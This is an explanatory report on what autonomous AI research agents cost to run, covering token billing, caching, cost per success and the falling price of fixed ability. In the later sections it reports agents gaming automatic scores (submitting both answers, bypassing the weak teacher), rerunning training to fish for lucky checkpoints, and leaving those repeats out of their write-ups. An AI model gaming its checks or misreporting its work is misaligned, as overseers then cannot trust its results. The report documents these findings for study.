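# What autonomous AI research agents cost to run, and whether the cost is falling

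## What a run costs and how the bill is counted

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again without a person at each step. It reads papers, writes code, runs experiments, studies the results and decides what to try next, sometimes for days. The cost of these agents, and whether it is falling, affects how much research people will hand over to them and how soon. The price of a given level of ability is falling fast, yet spending per researcher is rising, and studies that compare the cost of agents with human wages reach opposite conclusions. These findings seem to conflict partly because they count different things.

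A run is one attempt by an AI agent at a research task, from instruction to final output. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what agents do during a run. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent that used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate allowance for renting GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. The agents surveyed the literature, proposed hypotheses, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to automated reviewers and typeset finished papers. The researchers who had written the original papers rejected both.

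A run is a series of many small exchanges, called steps, between the model and the software around it, called the scaffold. The model only turns text into more text, so the scaffold carries out its commands. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the output to the record, and sends the whole record back to the model for the next step.

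Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a short word or part of one, which Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at about three quarters of an English word. The developer's computing work grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes, which nobody knows beforehand. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that a flat monthly fee suits chat products, whose typical users consume a bounded amount, but not agents, because even two runs at the same task can use very different numbers of tokens.

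Output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time. Fresh input tokens cost less. The cheapest tokens are cached input, which is text that the developer's servers have already processed and can reuse.

### The full sum

With those prices, the cost of a run is:

fresh input tokens × their price
\+ cached input tokens × their price
\+ output tokens × their price
\+ experiment compute
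\+ human time to set up and check

OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, describes its token charge as the number of tokens in each category times that category's rate, added up. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) add another category of input tokens because some developers charge extra for writing new text into the cache. Anthropic's surcharge is 25% of the input price if the text stays there for five minutes and 100% if it stays for an hour. There are also small fees, such as $10 per thousand web searches.

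Experiment compute is the processor time that the agent's experiments use, and it is usually billed separately from tokens. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents tried to rebuild published AI tools for biology, and an average attempt cost $10.32 in tokens and $10.74 in GPU rental. The proportions vary widely between projects. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined one research agent for which rented machines accounted for over 99 percent of the cost. Rental charges also continue while a machine sits idle waiting for the model's next instruction, so a slow model can raise the experiment bill without using any extra tokens.

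Human time is the cost that published figures most easily leave out. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, adds it to the model's cost as a separate amount, without assuming which is larger. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project of about ten weeks in which a person spent one to two hours a day, during active phases, watching for failures and unblocking the agent. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, that is $100 to $200 a day, many times the token bill of a typical *ReproBAIT* attempt. Checking the result adds more time, and Kirgis and colleagues note that in-depth grading of the kind they used takes an expert days.

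### Why long runs grow expensive

The model retains nothing between steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that every request in Claude Code, the company's own scaffold, must resend the full context: the standing instructions, every earlier message and every tool result. The customer therefore pays for the same text repeatedly.

Take an illustrative run of 100 steps. It starts from 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, which is realistic: Park and colleagues counted about 12,800 for Claude Code and 11,400 for OpenAI's Codex before any task begins. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, half of them the model's own output and half the results of its commands. The first step reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000, the hundredth 208,000. In general, a run of n steps that starts from S tokens and adds a tokens per step reads

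nS + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. Here that is 1 million plus 9.9 million, or 10.9 million input tokens, for an output of only 100,000. The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps, and in a long run it swamps the first.

The prices in the following table are $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens, and $0.50 per million input tokens reread from cache.

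| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading earlier text | 10,692,000 | $53.46 | $5.35 |
| Reading new text | 208,000 | $1.04 | $1.04 |
| Output | 100,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | 11,000,000 | $57.00 | $8.89 |

Caching cuts the bill from $57 to $8.89, but the bill still grows faster than the length of the run. A run of 200 steps, twice as long, would cost $214 without caching and about $28 with it, roughly three times the cached bill for the shorter run. Even at the discounted price, rereading makes up 60 percent of the $8.89. Real sessions are similar. Park and colleagues found that cached reading took up to 73 percent of the cost, and in the sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyses, the model read 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote.

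A model's headline price can therefore mislead a buyer of agents. The next table applies list prices from autumn 2026 to the same 100 steps, using Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price list. It includes the surcharge for writing to the cache, which for Fable 5.2 is an assumption based on Anthropic's usual rate.

| Model | Fresh input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Bill for the example run |
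|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $18.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $8.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $9.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $5.18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $2.59 |

Fable 5.2 costs 60 percent more than Opus 5 per token of fresh input or output, but the example run is cheaper on Fable 5.2 because its cached tokens cost less than half as much as Opus 5's. This comparison assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, but in practice different models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

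The discount also depends on the cache staying intact. Anthropic's servers compare the start of each request with what they recently processed, and they reprocess everything after the first change. Chang and colleagues found that the share of input read from the cache ranged from 99 percent in applications where the scaffold only appends to the record to 1 percent or less where it rearranges the record at every turn. For research agents, the cache can also expire while they wait for experiments. Near the end of the example run, rereading the input for one step costs about 10 cents from the cache and about $1 if the cache has expired. If the cache lasts one hour, an agent that checks a training job every two hours pays the higher price each time.

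Scaffolds can slow the growth by replacing the history with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. If the example run cut its context back to 10,000 tokens after step 50, total input would fall from 10.9 million tokens to 5.9 million, not counting the tokens used to produce the summary. The summary loses some detail, and the run costs more if the agent has to recover it.

### List prices and the developer's own cost

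Most published figures multiply token counts by the API price, which is the published rate for outside customers, but many customers pay a different rate. Anthropic charges half its usual rates for work that can wait in a batch and double for faster output on Claude Opus 5.5, and it negotiates discounts with large buyers. Subscriptions can make the difference much larger. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports on a project that used agents to translate seven mathematics papers into a form that a computer can check. The usage would have cost $13,681 at API prices, but the researchers had subscriptions and paid about $1,200.

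Neither figure is what the usage cost Anthropic. A developer pays for chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and those costs cannot be worked out from a price list. The API price may include a large profit margin, and a subscription may lose money on heavy users and recover it from light ones. The difference matters most when developers run agents on their own machines for their own research, because nobody pays the list price. Even then, the API price is relevant if the company is short of chips, because every token its own agents use is one it cannot sell, and the lost revenue is a real cost.

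### Cost per success

Customers pay for failed runs too. Cost per success allows for this by dividing total spending on all attempts by the number that succeed, or equivalently:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose one agent costs $9 per attempt and succeeds a third of the time, while another costs $20 and succeeds in 80 percent of attempts. The first costs $27 per success and the second $25, so the second is slightly cheaper despite its higher price per attempt. Reliability is worth more when checking is expensive. If a person must also spend $50 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $177 for the first agent and $87.50 for the second.

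Using the formula to forecast the cost of the next success means assuming that each new attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the last. Measurements of time horizon show that this assumption is often wrong.

### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks under time pressure, and the average of their successful times is used as the task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

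A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and METR finds that an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR looked at how an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts helps only with the tasks that had mixed results. The tasks that the agent always fails have no finite cost per success, even if the average across all the tasks is finite.

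The tasks are also narrower than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The people who supply the timings lack the background a regular employee would have, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert needs. The horizon doesn't include prices, and if those lengths are too long, multiplying them by a wage will overstate what a person would cost and make the agent look cheaper by comparison.

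### Four things that "cost" can mean

When people say that AI research is getting cheaper or more expensive, they may be referring to any of four quantities. The price per token is the developer's list price. The fixed-ability price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test, so it falls when a small new model matches last year's best. The bill per run is the cost of one attempt, which depends on the length of the run and the experiments as much as on prices. The cost ratio is the agent's spending on a task divided by what a person would earn for doing it.

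The first and third don't always move together, even in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer in its newer models, which cuts text into tokens, may produce up to 35 percent more tokens from the same text. At the same price per token, reading that text would then cost up to 35 percent more. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, one of its most expensive models per token, lowers the cost per task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. OpenAI has an interest in selling the model, but the arithmetic behind its claim is sound.

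The four measures can change by different amounts, and in different directions, at the same time. In an invented example, an agent in the first year spends $10 on a task that would take a person an hour and earn them $100. By the second year token prices have halved, and a small new model does the same task for $1. But the laboratory now gives its best agent projects that would take a person 40 hours, and these use a hundred times as many tokens. The price per token has fallen by half and the fixed-ability price by 90 percent, while the bill per run has risen fiftyfold to $500. A person would earn $4,000 for the same project, so the ratio of the agent's cost to a person's has risen from 0.10 to 0.125.

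## Reported bills for complete research projects

Reported bills for whole projects, in which agents go from a research question to a written result, range from less than a dollar to about $18,000. The cheap papers of 2024 and early 2025 scored well below conference standard on average. The $18,000 project produced a method that far outperformed what two researchers had achieved in a week.

### Papers for a few dollars

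In August 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released a system that writes machine-learning papers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reported a cost of less than $15 per paper. The system starts from one or two sample ideas and a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model in a few minutes. It proposes about fifty more ideas, drops those that resemble published work, and edits the program to test the rest, with up to five rounds of experiments for each idea. Then it fills in a conference template section by section and passes the paper to an automated reviewer.

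Lu and colleagues had four language models each work through 51 ideas about small diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. In this table, the cost per finished paper is the total cost divided by the number of papers.

| Model | Finished papers | Total cost | Cost per finished paper | Mean review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 38 | about $250 | $6.58 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | about $300 | $18.75 | 3.70 |
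| DeepSeek Coder | 31 | about $10 | $0.32 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405b | 21 | about $120 | $5.71 | 2.30 |

GPT-4o cost the most per paper partly because it had trouble producing LaTeX, the typesetting language, and left many papers unfinished. The totals evidently leave out the cost of running the experiments. Each set of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight H100s, powerful Nvidia GPUs, and $10 would not have rented them for that long. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments would add $192 per set, or about $5 for each of the 38 papers by Claude Sonnet 3.5. Lu and colleagues note that cheaper chips would probably have taken about as long, because the experiments were so small.

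The scores came from GPT-4o, which cost 25 to 50 cents per review. Lu and colleagues tested this automated reviewer on 500 real conference submissions and found it about as accurate as human reviewers overall. But it was more lenient. It accepted 31 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in a comparable experiment accepted 17 percent. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 6 on the same scale. The best paper by Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored exactly 6. If none of its other 37 papers did, a paper of that standard cost $250, even with lenient scoring.

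Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They compare the quality of its output to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". A third-year computer science student spent about five hours installing the system, then prepared the program and sample ideas it needs. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and one experiment meant to save energy used more computation. The finished manuscripts cited a median of five works, and several contained invented numbers.

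They still found it remarkable that a paper took $6 to $15 in model charges and 3.5 hours of human involvement. But at an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the human time would cost $350, at least 23 times the model charge.

Agent Laboratory, a system from January 2025, brought the reported price down to $2.33 per paper with GPT-4o. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) claims a saving of 84 percent over earlier systems, roughly the drop from $15 to $2.33. The two prices cover different work, because a person supplies the research idea in Agent Laboratory. Human evaluators also rated GPT-4o's papers the lowest of the models tested. Across those models, papers averaged 6.1 out of 10 from automated reviewers and 3.8 from human reviewers. That gap is a reason to distrust the AI Scientist's scores too.

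*OmniScientist* (2026) reports $2.63 per paper with Claude Sonnet 5 and $4.34 with GPT-5.6, with each paper taking half an hour or less. The price per generated paper was therefore about the same in August 2026 as in January 2025, although the models had improved a great deal. Nobody held the quality of the papers constant, so the fixed-ability price may still have changed.

Some projects spend more on each paper. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises an existing paper for about $65, most of it for model usage. Each revision involves five rounds of automated review and nine hours of experiments on one GPU. Revising thirty papers cost roughly $2,000, and the budget was the main limit on the size of the test. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the AI Scientist, reports that the system does better with more computation. One of the system's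 manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop that accepted about 70 percent of submissions.

### Six days and $3,000 per question

Kirgis and colleagues spent far more on each paper and used much stricter judges. In their method, called shadow evaluation, the researchers who wrote the original paper grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

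One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, is losing accuracy because new data differ from its examples. The researchers helped set budgets that they thought were enough for a substantive answer. The six days include a 24-hour extension, which Kirgis and colleagues granted after both agents submitted drafts that their own automated reviewer rated below the acceptance standard.

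Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several developers. Each had a budget of $3,000. The agent on the personality question spent $1,130 and the agent on the tabular question spent $1,235, according to Buntz (2026), *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. These sums exclude GPU rental. The experiments took hundreds of GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour would add hundreds of dollars and possibly over a thousand.

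The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the tabular paper scored 1, a strong reject. The graders objected to arbitrary choices of data, the lack of a new contribution and writing they could hardly follow. The tabular agent had tested a handful of warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. But the literature reviews impressed the graders, the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and a few minor findings interested them.

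Both bills stayed low because the agents had a poor sense of their resources. They could check their remaining money, GPU allowance and time at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days elaborating on a negative result. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Only one of the two used a prepaid $60 credit for the best reviewing tool available. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour.

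The $1,130 and $1,235 are therefore what the agents had spent when they stopped. The cost of a satisfactory answer is unknown, and these agents might not have been able to produce one at any price. Kirgis and colleagues think more time or money would have changed little, because the graders complained more about the choice of experiments than about their number. They think longer reasoning at each step is more likely to help. In earlier trials without it, the same model skimmed the literature and wrote worse papers.

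A repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in the opposite way. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of the allotted time left. Its model usage cost about $60 an hour, compared with $8 or $9 for the Claude runs. The agent spent most of the money testing hypotheses, began to scale up its best candidate late, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The draft had misformatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution.

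Some of the difference in spending comes from the setup. The Codex scaffold restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped early, so it could not leave money unspent as the Claude agents had. It also ran at a setting that coordinates several agents at once. With the same budget, work on the same question cost $1,235 or $3,000 depending on the model and scaffold, and the question went unanswered in both cases.

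People intervened three times during the Claude runs, to repair a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Judging the work took much longer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, reports that team members spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. At $100 an hour, that is more than $10,000, about twice the model usage bill for all three runs. An ordinary customer would not study the logs so closely, but would still have to spend time finding out that the paper was bad.

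The sample was only two questions, and the graders knew that an agent had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design. Stronger models have come out since. Even so, both rejections were clear, and the tabular project failed with two different models and scaffolds.

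### InnovationEval and the cost of experiments

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a narrower goal and a large allowance for experiments. In its test, InnovationEval, an agent must invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from general text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Epoch AI compared the agents' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and the SDPO paper was not in their models' training data.

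GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the full allowance would cost $6,000, which fits Owen and Bye's description of "thousands of dollars" in GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. But the method slowed training, and adjusting for training time reduced that figure to 15 percent. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

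Both agents spent some of their GPU time repeating nearly identical training runs when progress stalled, so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Each repeat uses as much GPU time as a real experiment. The repeats also create work for people, because Sol's write-up did not mention them and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

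A good idea alone would not have been enough to get good results from the GPU budget. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra achieved the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and nobody has added up what its inventors and other teams spent on ideas that failed. InnovationEval has also used only one human method so far, and another could give a different share for the same money.

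### Research with an automatic score

Agents have done much better where a computer can score each attempt. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents a problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

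gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a total cost of about $18,000 for nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for 800 agent-hours over five days. The total covers both tokens and model training and comes to $22 per agent-hour. The agents reached a score of 0.97, where 0 means that a student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23.

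The agents' hourly rate is low, but nine agents can use many hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $100 an hour, their seven-day week cost $11,200, excluding computing. On those assumptions the agents cost more in total, and the case for them depends on their much better result. It is unknown how much the researchers would have gained from another $7,000 worth of time, or from inventing methods instead of tuning old ones.

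The result depended on the agents' instructions as well as on spending. Wen and colleagues gave each agent in the successful team a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. A second team of nine had no such directions and converged on similar ideas. Anthropic reports that it reached almost three times the human result, which is a score of less than 0.7. The 800 hours are consistent with one team working for five days. The project also included the second team, many development runs and the researchers' own work on the test, so the total must have been more than $18,000.

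That work included catching agents that cheated. The scoring system allowed unlimited submissions, so agents submitted both possible answers to an item and kept the one that raised their score. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix.

The winning method also worked on other data, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the score by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their own adaptation of the idea was at fault. The $18,000 spent had not yet produced a better production model. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to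 automation.

In a second project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could train each new method for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the best method was then evaluated on a test the agents had never seen.

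For comparison, 28 experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 in tokens, and training about 150 methods adds some 75 GPU-hours. A single human idea that took the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

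Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents saw the result of every attempt. The winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. However, the agent had been optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

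Only the $22 hourly cost includes the computing for experiments, so the two projects don't show that the hourly cost fell from $22 to $4 within four months.

### Kosmos, a system sold by the run

Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, charges by the run for its research system, Kosmos. The customer provides an open-ended objective and a dataset, and receives scientific reports. *Kosmos* (2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours, each made up of about 200 smaller agent runs that share their findings. On average, a full run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

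A fixed price per run shifts the uncertainty about token use from the customer to the seller. The customer still risks paying for a run that finds nothing of value, and also pays to collect the data, which in a laboratory science can cost far more than the analysis.

The scientists who worked with Edison reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of research cycles, up to the 20 cycles tested. If computing costs grow at the same rate, each finding costs about the same in a long run as in a short one. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the tabular agent reached its conclusion early and mostly added caveats in the later days of its run. *Kosmos* presents seven discoveries, of which three match earlier findings by other researchers and four are new. A customer would need to know how many runs produced those seven to calculate a price per discovery from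 the price per run.

### The bills side by side

| Project | Date | Token bill | Experiment bill | Human help | Judged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues | August 2024 | $10–15 per paper | About 96 GPU-hours per 51 ideas, extra | Starting program, sample ideas | Mean of 3.82 for the best model, from an automated reviewer; accepted papers average about 6 |
| Agent Laboratory, Schmidgall and colleagues | January 2025 | $2.33 per paper | No separate figure | Research idea | 3.8 out of 10 from human reviewers, averaged across models |
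| AI Scientist, retested by Beel and colleagues | February 2025 | $6–15 per paper | Ran on the university's own computers | 3.5 hours per paper, plus setup | Poor; 5 of 12 experiments failed |
| *Kosmos* | November 2025 | Within the price of a run | Within the price of a run | Objective and dataset | Seven discoveries, four of them new |
| Weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues | April 2026 | $18,000, with experiments | Within the $18,000 | Problem, scoring system, starting directions | 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers |
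| Personality traits, Kirgis and colleagues | July 2026 | $1,130 | GPU credit, extra | Question and three interventions | 2 out of 6 |
| Tabular alarm with Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues | July 2026 | $1,235 | GPU credit, extra | Question and three interventions | 1 out of 6 |
| Tabular alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kirgis and colleagues | July 2026 | $3,000 | GPU credit, extra | Question | Rejected by automated reviewer |
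| Ten bad behaviours, Chen and colleagues | August 2026 | About $4 per agent-hour | About half a GPU-hour of training per method | Tests and rules | Beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours compared |
| Paper revision, *AppliedScientist* | September 2026 | Most of $65 per paper | 9 GPU-hours per paper | Existing paper | Scores from automated reviewers |
| InnovationEval, Owen and Bye | October 2026 | No figure in Epoch AI's summary | Thousands of dollars | Task and baseline | 15 percent of the human method's gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for Claude Fable 5 |

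A customer who pays $2.33 for a rejected paper still has no reliable answer, so the low price does not make the research cheap. The three shadow runs spent $5,365 on model usage without an acceptance, so their cost per accepted paper cannot be calculated. Low prices also do little to reduce the cost of identifying good papers. Suppose a system writes papers for $15 each, one in 20 is worth having, and an expert needs two hours at $100 an hour to judge each one. A good paper then costs $4,300, of which $300 goes to the system and $4,000 to the expert. If the system were free, the total would fall by only 7 percent.

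A rejected paper can still contain something useful, such as the minor findings in the shadow evaluations. People also produce rejected papers, so a fair comparison has to include failed human projects, which none of these studies counts.

Selective reporting makes successes look cheaper than they are. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many generated papers for blind review, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. The randomness of peer review makes this easier. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 5 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. At $15 each, the 20 papers cost $300, but the developer could truthfully announce an accepted paper that cost $15 to write. Neither figure includes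 the reviewers' time. Sakana was more open about its workshop test, disclosing that it submitted three papers and one passed.

Selection also happens within a project. *AppliedScientist* compares each original paper with its highest-scoring revision, although a second automated reviewer offers some protection against this bias and in at least one case preferred the original. Averaging the bills from Anthropic and from Kirgis and colleagues would mean little, because Anthropic picked a problem that could be scored automatically, while Kirgis and colleagues picked questions that need judgement. The shadow evaluations and InnovationEval are less prone to selective reporting because their designers fixed the questions beforehand and published the failures, but together they cover only three research questions.

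## How fast the price of a fixed level of ability is falling

The price of reaching a fixed test score is falling at least fivefold a year, according to most estimates. Holding the score constant matters because the quality of whole projects changes along with their price, so project bills can't show whether AI research is getting cheaper. But the evidence comes mainly from short questions with known answers, and the price of using the best model has not followed the same trend.

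### Building the index

To measure how fast the price is falling, an analyst first chooses a test and a score, such as 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. The analyst then calculates each model's cost per question by multiplying the number of tokens it uses by their price. Many models can be set to reason for longer or shorter, so one model may have several combinations of cost and score. For each date, the analyst looks for the cheapest model and setting that reach the chosen score.

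Here is an invented example for a score of 75 percent:

| Date | New model | Score | Cost per question | Lowest price for 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 78% | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| April | B | 76% | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| July | C | 60% | 1 cent | 20 cents |
| October | D | 75% | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Next January | E | 80% | 4 cents | 4 cents |

Model C is very cheap but misses the score, so it has no effect on the index. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the prices in the final column:

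ln(price) = a − b × years

Here b comes to 2.4, so the price falls by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11, each year.

The method becomes less reliable as more models come on the market. Test scores are noisy, so the more models there are, the more likely it is that a cheap one reaches the score by luck.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year

*The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report by Roodman with Luke Emberson (2026), provides the broadest recent index. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a range of scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 the price of a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

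The rate depends on the kind of task and on how long ago a model first reached the score, according to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*:

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
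| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A forecast that assumes the price of a two-year-old ability will fall 13-fold a year would therefore overstate the remaining savings.

The price in their main example also fell faster than the average. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or roughly 80-fold a year.

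The report compares AI with four earlier technologies and finds that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than the price of electricity. These multiples make sense as ratios of logarithmic rates, the b in the formula above. They can't be ratios of yearly factors, because 13 divided by 54 is less than one, which would mean that electricity's price had risen. If they are ratios of logarithmic rates, they imply the yearly falls in the next table. The periods come from Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

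| Technology | Period | AI's rate as a multiple | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2021–2026 | 1 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 5% |

The price of AI thus falls about as much in a quarter as the price of DNA sequencing fell in a year. But the comparison uses five years of data for AI and 21 to 81 years for the other technologies, and a technology's price can fall much faster for a few years than it does over decades. Investors may also be subsidizing AI prices, in which case the cost of providing the service has fallen more slowly than the price. Roodman and Bye consider the numbers reasonably representative but not exact.

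### Why other estimates differ

In March 2025, Epoch AI reported a much wider range, with prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score to be matched (Adamczewski, 2025, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*). The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls all occurred in the preceding year, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last. The study also measured the price per million tokens rather than per question, so a model that cost half as much per token but used ten times as many tokens would have looked cheaper.

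*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the price per token at the time. The prices come from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. The main analysis covers models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

| Test | Subject | Fall per year | 90 percent interval | Data points |
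|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A factor below one means the price rose, so the software data are consistent with no fall. As in Epoch AI's March 2025 study, the price fell fastest at higher levels of ability, 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

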